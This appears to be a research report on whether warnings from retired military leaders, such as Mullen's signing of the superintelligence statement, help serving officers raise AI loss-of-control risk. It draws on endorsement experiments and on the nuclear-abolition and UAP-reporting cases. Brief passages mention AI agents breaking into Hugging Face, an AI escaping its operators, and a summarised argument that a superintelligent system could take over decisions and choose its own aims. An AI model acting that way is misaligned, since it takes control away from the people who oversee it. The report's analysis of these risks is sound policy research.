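The differences among the three forms of opposition were too small to show that one worked better than another. Still, the retired commander was no less influential for having left the service, which is the best evidence in these experiments that retirement need not weaken an officer's word. None of the commanders gave a reason, so the public responded only to the fact that they were opposed. Mullen likewise signed the superintelligence statement without giving a reason.

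When the military objected, participants who had a lot of confidence in it shifted their opinions nearly three times as far as the others did. Serving officers presumably have more confidence in the military than most civilians do, which suggests a larger effect on them, but they also know enough about generals to discount what some of them say.

Military opposition even weakened people's support for a president of their own party, by about 7 points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans. Robinson attributed this partly to the subject, since people think soldiers know about war, and cautioned that a party leader's word may count for more on other issues. Golby and colleagues chose to study military intervention because it was "squarely within the zone of military expertise". Shanahan's warning about nuclear command would fall within that zone, but it is much less clear that people would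 see superintelligence as a matter of military expertise.

Robinson also tested whether surprise explains generals' influence. Military support for a humanitarian mission did not carry extra weight, though he had expected it to because people assume that commanders dislike such missions. In both stories, people were swayed when a commander contradicted the president. He thinks this may be because the public knows that a commander suffers professionally for doing so.

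A retired admiral who contradicts the Secretary of Defense on AI may impress the public by doing so. But the lieutenant colonel works for the Secretary, so quoting that admiral is riskier for her than quoting someone who hasn't contradicted him. An admiral who said only that the military should study loss of control might persuade the public less but be much easier for her to cite.

### When the listeners are veterans

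Service members and veterans made up 18% of the voters in the 2012 endorsement study, and they did not behave as the theory of cover predicts.

| What veterans heard | Supported Obama | Supported Romney |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about endorsements | 38% | 50% |
| The military supports Romney | 34% | 55% |
| The military supports Obama | 29% | 57% |

Support for Obama fell among veterans who heard that their comrades favoured him. Golby and colleagues acknowledged that the drop may be due to chance, since only 168 veterans received that message. They also suggested that veterans knew most of their comrades preferred Romney and resented being told otherwise.

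If the second explanation is right, civilians may believe whatever a survey reports about soldiers' views because they have little idea what soldiers think, while soldiers will reject a claim that doesn't match their own impression. The lieutenant colonel would therefore be unwise to write on her slide that military leaders are worried about superintelligence, because her general knows many military leaders and may never have heard one mention it. She can safely write that Mullen signed a statement, because the general can check that.

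Another experiment, on the war in Afghanistan, suggests that veterans respond strongly to how a military question is described. Defense One's *It Matters Whether Americans Call Afghanistan a Defeat* (2019) reports that researchers told some participants that the United States had lost the war. They told others that there had been no large terrorist attack on American soil since 2001 and that the country might soon be able to declare victory. Hearing about defeat reduced support for withdrawing the troops by 6 points among civilians, to 49%, and by 13 points among veterans and people on active duty, to 46%.

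The experiment cannot show whose word counts with soldiers, because no general or professor delivered its messages. But it shows that a few words about winning and losing can shift soldiers' opinions more than a commander's opposition shifted the public's in the studies of intervention. How an AI warning describes the danger may therefore matter as much as who signs it. For example, soldiers might respond differently to a warning about a system escaping its operators if it described the escape as a lost battle instead of a software failure.

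Neither study tested an audience that closely resembles colonels. Most veterans were never officers, and many left the forces decades ago. They also have no superior to worry about when they give their opinion of a candidate or a war, and that worry is the lieutenant colonel's entire difficulty.

### How many retired officers take sides

Retired officers take public political positions often enough that serving officers have had practice discounting their views. *Not Putting Their Money Where Their Mouth Is* (Griffiths and Simon, 2021) counted 1,340 presidential endorsements by 1,041 retired flag officers between 2004 and 2016. According to an opinion article in the Miami Herald, one in seven has endorsed a candidate since the end of the Cold War.

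Republicans received about eight times as many endorsements as Democrats. The gap was widest in 2012, when 501 retired flag officers backed Romney and 5 backed Obama. In 2016 Hillary Clinton had 110 and Donald Trump 88. The Federalist is a partisan outlet, but the number in its *More Than 200 Retired Admirals and Generals Endorse Trump* (2024) is in line with earlier elections.

Two of the retired leaders who have spoken about AI took opposite sides on retired officers endorsing political candidates. Danzig organised the endorsements for Obama's 2008 campaign. According to Golby and colleagues, he compared them to weapons, saying that "when one side engages in the practice it's risky for the other to disarm". He had reservations about asking for them, but he doubted that they did much to politicise the military and had seen no effect on trust between political appointees and serving officers.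 He also valued the retired officers' advice to the campaign.

After the 2008 election, while chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Mullen became the first prominent officer on active duty to call for an end to retired officers' political endorsements. His record of telling retired officers to stay out of party politics should help him as a messenger on AI. But in 2020, after the authorities cracked down on protesters near the White House, he questioned President Trump's leadership in an Atlantic article called "I Cannot Remain Silent". *Speaking Out* (2023) counts this as a breach of his own advice. An officer who cites Mullen to her general in 2026, with Trump in office again, has to consider whether the general will remember him for the advice or for the article.

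Griffiths and Simon also tried to work out why retired officers endorse candidates by matching endorsements with campaign donations. They concluded that about 10 of the 1,041 endorsers hoped for personal gain, 193 wanted to advance their political beliefs, and the rest, more than 800, wanted to show solidarity with friends and former colleagues. They inferred these motives from donations, but a retired general may hold strong beliefs without donating.

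*Speaking Out* reports on an anonymous online survey sent to 39 retired flag officers between December 2020 and January 2021, which 23 completed. Although peers had urged 69% of respondents to endorse a candidate, respondents ranked peer pressure as the least important influence on whether they spoke out. They ranked democratic institutions, the Constitution and their own moral convictions highest.

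People are often poor judges of what influences them, and few generals would want to admit that they signed because a friend asked. If Griffiths and Simon are right, the number of retired leaders who sign a warning about AI depends a good deal on whether someone they respect invites them. One well-connected admiral could then gather forty signatures. A general who saw the list might discount it, because signatures gathered through friendship add little to the first few.

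The survey also suggests which subjects retired officers feel free to discuss. Most respondents had written opinion articles and given television interviews on foreign policy, and few felt uncomfortable doing so. But 71% were uncomfortable endorsing a candidate, apparently including some of the 32% who had done it. A warning about AI would probably feel to them more like an article on foreign policy than like an endorsement.

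One respondent thought that retired officers should speak publicly only rarely, and that their comments should be "based on unique expertise, and constructive". A retired admiral who applied that standard would hesitate to comment on superintelligence, since he has no unique expertise in it. Another respondent worried about making a successor's job harder. The researchers warned against generalising from their 23 respondents to the population of more than 7,500 retired flag officers. They had reached the respondents largely through their own contacts, and 18 of the 23 had served in the Army.

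### What partisanship costs the speaker

Robinson's later experiment shows that partisan activity can quickly spoil a retired commander's reputation. In November 2017, 1,038 people each read a profile of a retired officer with combat tours, senior commands and several degrees. The profiles varied at random in what he did after retiring. In some, he stayed out of party politics and took up historical research. In others, he appeared often on cable news and joined a Democratic or Republican campaign as an adviser. Participants then rated his expertise and trustworthiness.

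| Who rated the officer | Democratic activist | Republican activist |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19.9% less credible | No significant change |
| Independents | 1.0% less credible | 9.0% less credible |
| Democrats | 6.8% more credible | 17.0% less credible |

These figures compare each activist with the nonpartisan officer. People objected to an officer joining the other side, but not to political activity in general, contrary to what many scholars of the military had assumed. Democrats thought more highly of an officer who joined their side.

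Participants also rated his expertise lower, although every version of him had the same military record. Republicans rated the Democratic activist's expertise 17.2% lower, and Democrats rated the Republican's 15.5% lower. If a retired admiral campaigns for one party, the other party's supporters may therefore think he knows less about war, and they may doubt his knowledge of AI even more.

Serving officers have private party loyalties. Griffiths and Simon note that the Republican lead in endorsements mirrors Heidi Urben's 2010 findings on the party loyalties of active-duty Army officers. If officers judge retired commanders as the public does, then citing a retired admiral whom they associate with the Democrats would do little to protect an officer with a Republican superior. Former service secretaries and defence secretaries face this problem more than former officers do, because they usually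 served as one party's political appointees.

Officers may be more forgiving, however. *Speaking Out* reports that many active-duty officers support retired colleagues who speak publicly on political issues. This helps retired leaders who want to be heard, but it doesn't show that officers would quote them to their superiors, because a person can defend someone's right to speak and still not want to be associated with them.

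### What it costs the military

Some people fear that outspoken retired officers damage the forces they left, partly because the public confuses retired officers with serving ones. In surveys that the research organisation NORC ran for Golby and Feaver in 2019 and 2020, roughly 60% of Americans thought retired officers' views closely or somewhat closely reflected those of active-duty personnel. Almost 80% of civilians who followed military news closely thought so.

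The public also knows very few generals. Nearly 60% of respondents either had not heard of James Mattis and David Petraeus or did not know whether they had retired. More than 80% could not recognise other officers who were often in the news, including Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Campaigners who feature Mullen's name are therefore relying mostly on his rank with the public. Serving officers will know the names much better, so they will respond, favourably or unfavourably, to the particular person.

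The evidence is mixed on whether endorsements lower trust in the military. In the 2012 experiment, 77% of participants had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, whether or not they had heard about an endorsement. But those who had heard about one were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to apply an unflattering description, such as violent or racist, to most members of the military.

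In a later experiment, Golby and Feaver found larger effects when they told people that the military was behaving in a partisan way. Democrats who heard that it was siding with Republicans lowered their ratings of its competence, ethics and honesty by 10 to 16 points, and Republicans who heard the reverse lowered theirs by 11 to 15. The experiment probably overstates the effect of a single open letter, because partisanship by the military itself is a more serious charge than a few retired officers endorsing a candidate.

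Trust in the military also varies from person to person, for reasons a letter won't change. Margulies and Blankshain (2022), in *Specific Sources of Trust in Generals*, examined five proposed reasons for this trust, including performance, personal connection and partisanship. They concluded that people's own circumstances and loyalties shape how they judge the military's performance and professionalism. So even a careful, nonpartisan admiral will persuade some listeners and not others.

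For now, a warning about AI is less likely to make retired leaders look partisan than an endorsement is. But if one party took up a ban on superintelligence and the other opposed it, leaders who had already signed a call for a ban would look partisan to the opposing party's supporters, even if they had said nothing new.

### From wars to AI

Older polling on AI suggests that the public would at least listen to the military. In a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, Americans had more confidence in university researchers and the military to develop AI than in most other organisations. The survey predates ChatGPT and the public disputes over AI of 2026, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Trusting the military to build AI is also different from believing a retired admiral who says that nobody should build it. Someone who trusts the military a great deal might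 conclude that it could handle superintelligence safely.

Maxey (2025), in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, found that two decades of war in Iraq and Afghanistan had widened the military's lead over politicians in public confidence. A retired commander thus starts with an advantage over a politician who says the same thing. For the lieutenant colonel, though, the relevant comparison is between a commander and a scientist.

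Researchers have also surveyed officers about AI directly. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who studies military technology, has asked American officers whether they trust AI-enabled weapons and would support using them. Such surveys show that officers will answer questions about AI, but they provide little evidence of whether an officer would raise the possibility that a company will lose control of a superintelligent machine. When an officer says whether he trusts a targeting system, he is judging a tool he may have to use, and he can do so without embarrassment.

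The experiments on generals' influence described above recorded private answers to questions about candidates, wars and retired officers. None measured what a serving officer would say in front of a superior.

### The missing experiment

Testing the theory properly would take about 1,400 serving officers, randomly divided into four equal groups. All of them would read the same short warning that a company might build an AI system and permanently lose control of it. One group would see the warning attributed to a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one to a professor of computer science, and one to the head of an AI company, while the fourth would see no name. Each officer would then say whether they would include the warning in their next briefing to their commander on the risks of the coming decade.

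The version without a name shows how many officers would brief the warning on its merits. Comparing the chairman with the professor tests whether military rank adds to the effect of a respected name. The company head is included because he knows the technology and has a commercial interest in it, so officers might believe him more than the professor or suspect him of advertising.

The number of officers depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 30% would brief the professor's version and 40% the admiral's. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none (its significance level). The standard formula for the number in each group is

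*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.30, *p*₂ is 0.40 and *p̄* is their average, 0.35, which gives about 356 officers in each group. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more officers, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Share willing to brief the warning | Officers in each group | Officers in all four groups |
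|---|---|---|
| Rises from 30% to 40% | 356 | 1,424 |
| Rises from 30% to 37% | 713 | 2,852 |
| Rises from 30% to 33% | 3,763 | 15,052 |

The two smaller differences match the effects of military opposition and military support in the 2013 study of the public. If an admiral sways officers only as much as generals swayed civilians in that study, 356 officers in each group would be too few. One class at a war college would probably be too small to detect even the largest effect, so several colleges would have to take part. Researchers who wanted to compare the admiral with each of the other three versions should also set a stricter significance level, because making three comparisons increases the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% level by three raises the number needed in each group to about 475.

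It would be dishonest to put Mullen's name on a warning he never gave, so researchers would need a text that the people named have endorsed. They could use the superintelligence statement, which Mullen and several professors signed, if they can find a company head among the other signatories. But the statement asks for a ban, and an officer who takes the danger seriously might still refuse to brief it because he opposes the ban. It would be better to write a paragraph on loss of control and persuade a retired chairman, a professor and a company head to endorse it. The researchers would have to print each person's former or present position beside the name, since a young major may not remember who was chairman in 2011.

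Two more questions would help to separate cover from persuasion. One would ask officers how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI, and the other would ask how they expect their commander to react. If the admiral gives cover, officers should expect less ridicule when his name is on the warning, whatever they think of the danger. Recording their party loyalties would also help, because Robinson's results suggest that the same admiral could help one officer and hurt another.

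Asking people what they would put in a briefing is a poor substitute for observing what they put in one. A staff college could get closer to real behaviour by inviting every participant to submit a slide for a real session on long-term risks, with a general in the room. Some officers who said yes on the questionnaire would presumably write about drones instead. The general could rate the slides before learning about the experiment, which would show whether the officers had judged their superior correctly.

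Random assignment would keep outside events from biasing the comparison. If an AI system caused a serious incident halfway through the study, officers in all four groups would hear about it, so any difference between the groups would still come from the name. A survey taken before and after an admiral's announcement could not separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of such an incident.

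The researchers would have to interpret a finding of no difference cautiously. With 356 officers in each group, and about 30% of each willing to brief the warning, the admiral could still have an advantage of up to about seven points over the professor.

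## Two earlier cases: nuclear abolition and unidentified aircraft

Nobody has run that experiment on serving officers, but former insiders have spoken out before on subjects that their serving colleagues avoided. In December 1996, retired generals and admirals called for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Officials listened politely but kept their policy. Starting in 2017, former Pentagon officials and Navy pilots said publicly that American aircrews kept meeting objects they could not identify, and within two years the pilots had an official procedure for reporting them.

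### The statements of December 1996

General Lee Butler commanded America's nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines until he retired from the Air Force in 1994. He had been the last head of Strategic Air Command and then the first head of US Strategic Command, which replaced it. On 4 December 1996 he and General Andrew Goodpaster, NATO's supreme commander in Europe from 1969 to 1974, released a joint statement in Washington.

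The retired generals and admirals argued that nuclear weapons had lost much of their use when the Cold War ended, while the risks of accident, theft and unauthorised launch remained. They wanted the United States and Russia to lead deep cuts, take weapons off alert so that they could not be launched at very short notice, and put the warheads in storage. Their "ultimate objective" was complete elimination, though they admitted that nobody could say whether or when this would be feasible. The text appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Pro-Nuclear-Weapon-Abolition statements by Retired Generals & Admirals* (1996).

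The next day, 61 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries released a longer statement in London. They described themselves as "military professionals" with "an intimate and perhaps unique knowledge" of their countries' security, and called nuclear weapons "a clear and present danger to the very existence of humanity". They demanded large cuts in stockpiles, a gradual end to high alert, and a declared policy of "continuous, complete and irrevocable elimination".

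They also proposed that the United States and Russia each cut their arsenals to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads, with the other nuclear states joining in later. Abolition, they said, would need worldwide inspection and an agreed way to stop cheats by force. They accepted that the nuclear powers would not agree to a timetable. An officer briefing others on this statement could have presented figures and a first step, which the thirty-word statement that Mullen signed in 2025 does not provide.

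Nineteen of the signatories were American and 18 were Russian. Some accounts give 60 names instead of 61 because the list in *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1997) leaves out General William Odom, a former director of the National Security Agency. Butler and Goodpaster signed only their own statement and are not among the 61, so 63 retired officers took part over the two days.

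Few people could know the subject as Butler did. He told Truthout, in *Ex-Chief of Nuclear Forces Still Dismayed by Deterrence Theory*, that at least once a month while he was in command, an officer telephoned him without warning to report that missiles seemed to be flying towards the United States. It was always a drill, but at first he could not be sure. He then had to call a stand-in for the president, explain the options and get a decision within about ten minutes. The stand-in would ask for his recommendation and always accept it. He usually recommended the largest attack, under a plan that covered some 12,000 targets.

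Other signatories had comparable experience. General Charles Horner, who had commanded American missile forces, told The Christian Science Monitor in *New Allies in the Bid To Ban Nuclear Arms* that nuclear weapons were "losing their utility at a rapid rate" and that owning them was immoral and corroded the country.

### How officials and other officers answered

A White House deputy press secretary replied within a day that nuclear deterrence would remain "the cornerstone of our strategy", if not forever then for some time, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Over 60 retired military leaders call for nuclear weapons abolition* (1996).

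Ten weeks later a Senate subcommittee devoted its first hearing to the question the generals had raised. Its chairman, Thad Cochran, said their statements had stirred up quite a controversy. Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the senators that Butler's and Goodpaster's views were "always entitled to great respect", but he disagreed with them. He saw no reasonable prospect that every nuclear power would disarm, and he said the United States would need nuclear weapons as long as any other country kept them. Even if they all agreed to disarm, he argued, inspections would have to continue through a grave crisis or even a war, when each side would wonder whether the other had secretly begun to build a bomb. He also thought that nuclear weapons had made conventional war less likely.

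Slocombe could be courteous partly because he and the generals disagreed less than it seemed. The United States had accepted disarmament as a distant goal in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and President Clinton had reaffirmed that goal at the United Nations a few months before. Slocombe objected only to pursuing abolition in the near term, and the generals had not set a date for it.

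Two days before the hearing, General Eugene Habiger, who then held Butler's old job at Strategic Command, spoke on the subject to the Atlantic Council, a think tank that Goodpaster co-chaired. Without naming Butler, Habiger (1997) wrote in *Deterrence in a New Security Environment* that "one cannot quarrel with" people who seek to eliminate nuclear weapons once the necessary conditions are met, but that those conditions did not exist. He warned that very deep cuts, or taking whole forces off alert, could be dangerous in a crisis.

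Habiger also said that the Second World War killed about 2.5% of the world's population, while wars in the fifty years of the nuclear age had killed less than half of 1%. These figures are consistent with the view that nuclear weapons prevent large wars, but they would be the same if alliances, trade or luck had prevented them. The 61 officers had already written in their statement that nobody could determine how far the weapons had deterred war.

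Retired leaders disagreed with Butler more bluntly. On the day Butler spoke, James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, called abolition unachievable and perilous. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as arguing that the fewer weapons the world had, the more a country would gain by having just a few. General Russell Dougherty, who had also led Strategic Air Command, found it "terrifying" to imagine a disarmed America facing a nuclear-armed rogue state. *Nuclear Abolition* (1998), an editorial in the same magazine, which is the Air Force Association's journal, quoted Dougherty and argued that people whose experience was at least as good as Butler's disagreed with him.

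That limits the cover a retired leader can provide. An officer who cited Butler to a sceptical superior in 1997 could expect the superior to cite Dougherty or Schlesinger in reply. An officer who cites Mullen today is a little better off, because no retired leader of Mullen's rank seems to have argued publicly that the danger of superintelligence is imaginary.

These critics knew nuclear weapons well and took the idea of abolition seriously, but they thought Butler's conclusion was wrong or dangerous. Goodpaster told the senators about a different complaint, from senior military colleagues who felt that calls for cuts belittled the people who had manned the nuclear forces in the Cold War. He answered it at length, saying that he had been responsible for some 7,000 nuclear weapons in NATO and was sure they had helped to keep the peace. Calling for cuts therefore risked seeming disloyal. A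 distinguished reputation protects less against that charge than against ridicule, and fame may even make a general who changes his mind look more disloyal.

Goodpaster also drew back from the word "abolition". He told the hearing that nobody knew how to eliminate every nuclear weapon prudently, and that arguing about it at that time was "diversionary and to a degree counterproductive". He proposed going down to between 100 and 200 weapons. This was consistent with the careful wording of the joint statement but not with the press advisory, which had advertised "an unprecedented statement for the elimination of nuclear weapons". A serving officer who repeated the advisory would have misrepresented the position of one of the two generals she was relying on.

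### What happened to Butler, to policy and to other officers

In February 1998, when a moderator asked what happens to an officer who breaks with military orthodoxy, Butler said that "countless" colleagues, some still serving, had phoned or written in support. In his experience, people had only applauded the attempt to reopen the subject, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Question and Answer Session at the National Press Club Newsmakers Luncheon*. But in his 2016 memoir, he wrote that joining the anti-nuclear camp "put my reputation in the balance" and lost him "innumerable friends". He recalled a fellow retired officer asking him, on the way to a speech, whether he worried about comforting the country's enemies and insulting the people he used to command.

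Both accounts may be true, since people who agreed with him had a reason to write and those who disagreed could stop calling. He was also campaigning in 1998 and had reason to sound encouraging.

Butler kept his distance from peace groups because he feared that a close alliance would hurt his influence with government officials and military leaders. He later described himself to Kazel as a "reluctant activist", in *Gen. Lee Butler to Nuclear Abolition Movement*. He founded his own organisation in 1999, but it lasted only about two years. By the time of that interview, he thought campaigners should not bother with political and military leaders, because "their minds are made up", and should talk to the public instead. Des Browne has taken the opposite course by advising ControlAI, and Butler's experience suggests that independence alone would not have gained Browne much.

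The Center for Public Integrity concluded that Butler's campaign did little to change the direction of nuclear policy under three presidents. The record on the signatories' demands supports that. Butler pointed out in early 1998 that the American and Russian presidents had since agreed at Helsinki to aim for lower limits, as Arms Control Today reported. But Slocombe had told the Senate before Helsinki that the administration was ready to negotiate further cuts, so it probably needed no push from the generals. The Helsinki plan also never became a treaty.

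By 2015 each country deployed about 1,500 warheads, the upper end of what the 61 officers had proposed. But the officers had also complained that treaties let both sides keep warheads in reserve, and the American stockpile still held 4,571. About 450 American land-based missiles were still on high alert, almost twenty years after the officers asked for this to end. President Obama endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons in 2009, but Butler said that Obama had reached that view as a student.

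Butler changed more in uniform than he did as a campaigner after 1994. At a 1989 Energy Department meeting on a costly expansion of warhead production, Butler, then a planner on the Joint Staff, said the military would halve its requirements. As a commander he helped persuade the first President Bush to take nuclear bombers off alert, and then organised the end of Strategic Air Command. Angry staff at its headquarters sold T-shirts that read "The Butler did it". The Cold War was ending and his superiors wanted cuts, so he had an easier audience than he did later, but he also had the authority to give orders, which he lacked after he left the military.

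There is little sign that serving officers joined Butler in publicly calling for abolition. The colleagues who supported him did so in private letters and calls. The profession did discuss the subject. The Wilson Quarterly's *Scrap the Nukes?* noted an article in the spring 1997 issue of *Parameters*, the Army War College's journal, but that article defended nuclear weapons.

In June 2000, some retired officers joined religious leaders to call for a ban on nuclear weapons, according to USCCB's *Retired U.S. Military Leaders Join Nation's Clergy*. Years later, General James Cartwright, another former head of Strategic Command, argued against keeping land-based missiles, also after retiring.

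The best evidence for cover in this episode is Butler's account of Goodpaster's influence on him. In *National Press Club Remarks*, Butler (1996) said that Goodpaster had been a role model for generations of younger officers, and that he had found Goodpaster's public views on nuclear risk compelling during his own "long and arduous intellectual journey". So a retired general's words seem to have affected a serving one. But Butler was already reading the war plan and taking part in the drills, and he waited until he had left the service to call for abolition.

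### Pilots who saw something

The Air Force investigated reports of unidentified flying objects until 1969, when it closed Project Blue Book, its last public programme for doing so. For decades afterwards, military pilots who saw something odd had no standard way to report it and good reason to keep quiet. In November 2004 Commander David Fravor, who led a squadron of Navy fighters, saw a white, wingless object manoeuvring over the sea off southern California. He later said his shipmates teased him about it.

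His account became widely known in December 2017, when the New York Times published it along with Navy videos and a report on a small Pentagon programme that had studied such sightings. Luis Elizondo, who said he had run the programme, had resigned two months earlier. Christopher Mellon, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence for intelligence, has said he gave the paper the videos. In March 2018 he complained in the Washington Post that the armed services were not sharing what they knew about these encounters. He also helped put pilots in touch with congressional staff.

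None of these men was a retired leader as this report uses the term. Mellon had been a fairly senior civilian, and Fravor had retired as a commander, two ranks below the lowest admiral.

Mellon and Elizondo had both joined a company founded by the rock musician Tom DeLonge, which sold entertainment as well as studying sightings. This gave sceptics plenty to mock, but the subject still became more respectable. The pilots had first-hand knowledge, and the videos gave officers something to discuss other than whether the witnesses were sane.

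The Navy set up a standard reporting procedure in March 2019 and confirmed publicly in April that it was drafting new guidance. It treated unauthorised or unidentified aircraft entering military airspace as a matter of flight safety and security. It also said it had been briefing members of Congress and their staff who had asked about the sightings. In May the New York Times quoted Lieutenant Ryan Graves, then a Navy pilot, on objects his squadron had encountered off the East Coast.

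Congress then asked for a public assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in June 2021. That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a permanent office and standardise reporting across the services. A December 2022 law added a secure way for people to report what they knew despite secrecy agreements, and banned reprisals against them.

The 2021 assessment covered 144 reports from the previous 17 years, most of them from the last two. By the end of August 2022 the total had risen to 510. Of the 366 additions, 247 were new and the other 119 had come to light late or fell outside the earlier period. On first analysis, more than half of the additions looked like balloons, drones or airborne clutter. In 2024 the Pentagon's office reported that it had found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology in any sighting. Pilots could therefore report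 an odd object respectably without anyone having to accept that it was extraterrestrial.

It is harder to establish whether stigma fell. The 2021 assessment stated that it had lessened as senior people in science, policy, the military and intelligence discussed the subject seriously in public, although fear for their reputations might still keep many observers silent. This is close to an official endorsement of the theory of cover, but the assessment gave no measurement, and the senior people it described were not all retired. Officials later attributed part of the rise in reports to lower stigma, but they ran the programme and so had an incentive to think it was working. Graves, who by then led a campaign for safer skies, told a House hearing in July 2023 that sightings were still badly underreported.

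### Former insiders or the reporting form

The 2021 assessment linked the rise in reports to pilots' growing awareness of the Navy's new reporting procedure. But Mellon and Fravor had gone public only about fifteen months before the procedure began, and nobody had counted reports consistently before then. Comparing the dates therefore cannot separate the procedure's effect from that of the two men's publicity.

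Comparing the Navy with the Air Force gives limited evidence that publicity from former insiders does not produce many reports unless there is somewhere to send them. Air Force pilots could read the same newspapers and watch the same videos, but their service did not adopt the Navy's reporting procedure until November 2020. Most of the data in the 2021 assessment came from the Navy. After the Air Force adopted the procedure, its aviators became a major source of new reports. However, the two services fly in different places with different sensors, and drones and balloons were becoming more common, which could also explain the pattern.

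The former insiders probably mattered most at an earlier stage, when they got the attention of Congress. Congress then pressed the Navy to act by asking questions, and the Navy's procedure made it normal for pilots to report sightings. Former intelligence chiefs such as John Brennan also discussed the sightings seriously in public, but only after the Navy had acted.

A reporting procedure gives an officer a reason not to stay silent, which an endorsement doesn't. Take the lieutenant colonel who values raising her subject at 2 and ridicule at minus 10, and who speaks only if the chance of ridicule is below 20%. Suppose her superiors order staff to report such concerns, and she now values silence at minus 1 because someone may ask why she kept quiet. She will then speak at any chance of ridicule below 30%, even if the order doesn't make ridicule less likely. A weak endorsement that lowered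 the chance from 30% to 25% would have left her silent before the order, but would now be enough for her to speak.

### The two cases compared

| | Nuclear abolition | Unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge | Yes: Butler had run the war plan | Yes for the pilots, mostly second-hand for Mellon |
| Opposed current policy | Yes, on numbers and alert | Hardly: they asked for better reporting |
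| Formal channel followed | No | Yes, from March 2019 |
| Serving people spoke more | Privately, with no clear public change | Yes, mainly through the channel |

The outcomes may have differed because Butler opposed existing policy and Fravor did not. Direct knowledge does not explain the difference, since Butler had as much of it as any pilot. The Navy could give Fravor what he wanted without admitting that any weapon or plan was mistaken, and it gained information about its own airspace. To give Butler what he wanted, the Pentagon would have had to dismantle forces it considered essential.

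The Pentagon wants AI quickly, so an officer who repeats a call to halt superintelligence may seem to be working against her own service, as Butler did. Such a call also attracts ridicule, which was a problem for the pilots but never Butler's main difficulty. Butler and the pilots had direct knowledge of their subjects, but no one has yet seen a superintelligence escape control, so Mullen is in a weaker position on this point than either Butler or Fravor.

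Other warnings from retired leaders look more like the pilots'. Shanahan, who ran military AI programmes, asks the Pentagon to study and disclose its use of AI in nuclear assessments without giving up AI. Danzig wanted rival powers to report accidents to each other. An armed service could start with a form for its own people to record every time an AI system did something its operators had not authorised. The form would not settle whether superintelligence is dangerous, but officers could discuss loss of control by referring to recent incidents. Official bodies on AGI could conceivably provide a similar channel for larger risks.

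Two cases cannot show that this would work. They differ in policy, reporting channel and kind of stigma, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. Other events also contributed to both outcomes. Relations with Russia worsened after 1996, which would have made disarmament harder whoever asked for it, and better sensors and cheap drones gave pilots more to report. Both cases are also well known because the former insiders attracted attention, and a fair sample would include forgotten warnings. Adding an obvious third case, retired generals' warnings about climate change, would not fix this, because people remember those warnings too.

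A better test would start from a list of every public warning by former insiders over several decades, regardless of outcome. The most useful cases would be those where the features do not occur together, such as a warning that opposed policy but still led to a reporting channel, or a channel that a service created without pressure from former members.

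## What changed in defence institutions, and what else explains it

If warnings from retired leaders made catastrophic AI risk easier to discuss, people in American defence institutions should have discussed it more afterwards. Congress and the Pentagon paid more attention to advanced AI in 2026 than in 2023. But a senator had drafted the most important new measure before Mullen signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. By the autumn of 2026, an AI break-in, the heads of AI companies and the President had also given officers reasons to raise the subject.

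| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | A Marine Corps University journal publishes an article on an AI that takes over a society's decisions |
| May 2023 | Scientists and company heads sign the extinction statement |
| 31 July 2025 | A senator introduces a bill for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI |
| 22 October 2025 | The Statement on Superintelligence appears with Mullen's signature |
| 18 December 2025 | The steering committee becomes law |
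| 3 March 2026 | Another senator writes to Hegseth about the committee's work |
| 16 June 2026 | A congressman proposes a Pentagon programme to prepare for AGI |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 September 2026 | The head of Anthropic calls for slower development |
| 29 September 2026 | The White House announces a "super intelligence" order and accord |
| October 2026 | The President's AI task force holds its first meeting |

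### An article from the spring of 2023

Ben Zweibelson, a retired Army infantry officer, was running an innovation group at U.S. Space Command when he wrote *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), about machines taking over decisions from people. He took the word "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a single authority that makes all the highest-level decisions for a civilisation. No emperor or government has held such authority, but Zweibelson thought a sufficiently advanced AI might. The Marine Corps University's journal published the article before the extinction statement appeared. Journals usually take months to review and edit articles, so he probably wrote it before the pause letter too.

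Zweibelson argued that people have always decided what to use weapons for, from chariots to drones, and have devised every theory of war. An AI far more intelligent than its makers might develop ideas about war that no commander could follow. People might still have to approve its decisions, but they couldn't judge what they were approving, and the AI might go on to choose its own aims. He thought such a system might end war altogether, or that states that had one might fight a catastrophic war against states still trying to build one.

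"Killer robots get chuckles from the military audience," he wrote, and the audience then moves on to more immediate matters. To prepare his readers, he recalled a 1903 newspaper article, published a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew, that predicted aeroplanes would take another ten million years. But he also called much of the panic about AI exterminating humanity irrational, blamed it partly on popular culture, and thought a superintelligent singleton was decades or even centuries away. He could ask soldiers to take loss of control seriously partly because he distanced himself from fears of extinction.

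Zweibelson wrote about the subject without a retired leader's endorsement, and his main authority was a philosopher. But he had advantages that the lieutenant colonel lacks, because he had already left the Army, his job was to think about innovation, and readers of an academic journal are more likely to expect odd ideas than a general at a briefing is. One article can't show that the subject was common, and Zweibelson himself complained that there was no serious military debate about it. Two years later, Beall heard quiet talk at war colleges and in military journals of pre-emptive war over AGI, so some debate had probably begun before Mullen signed anything.

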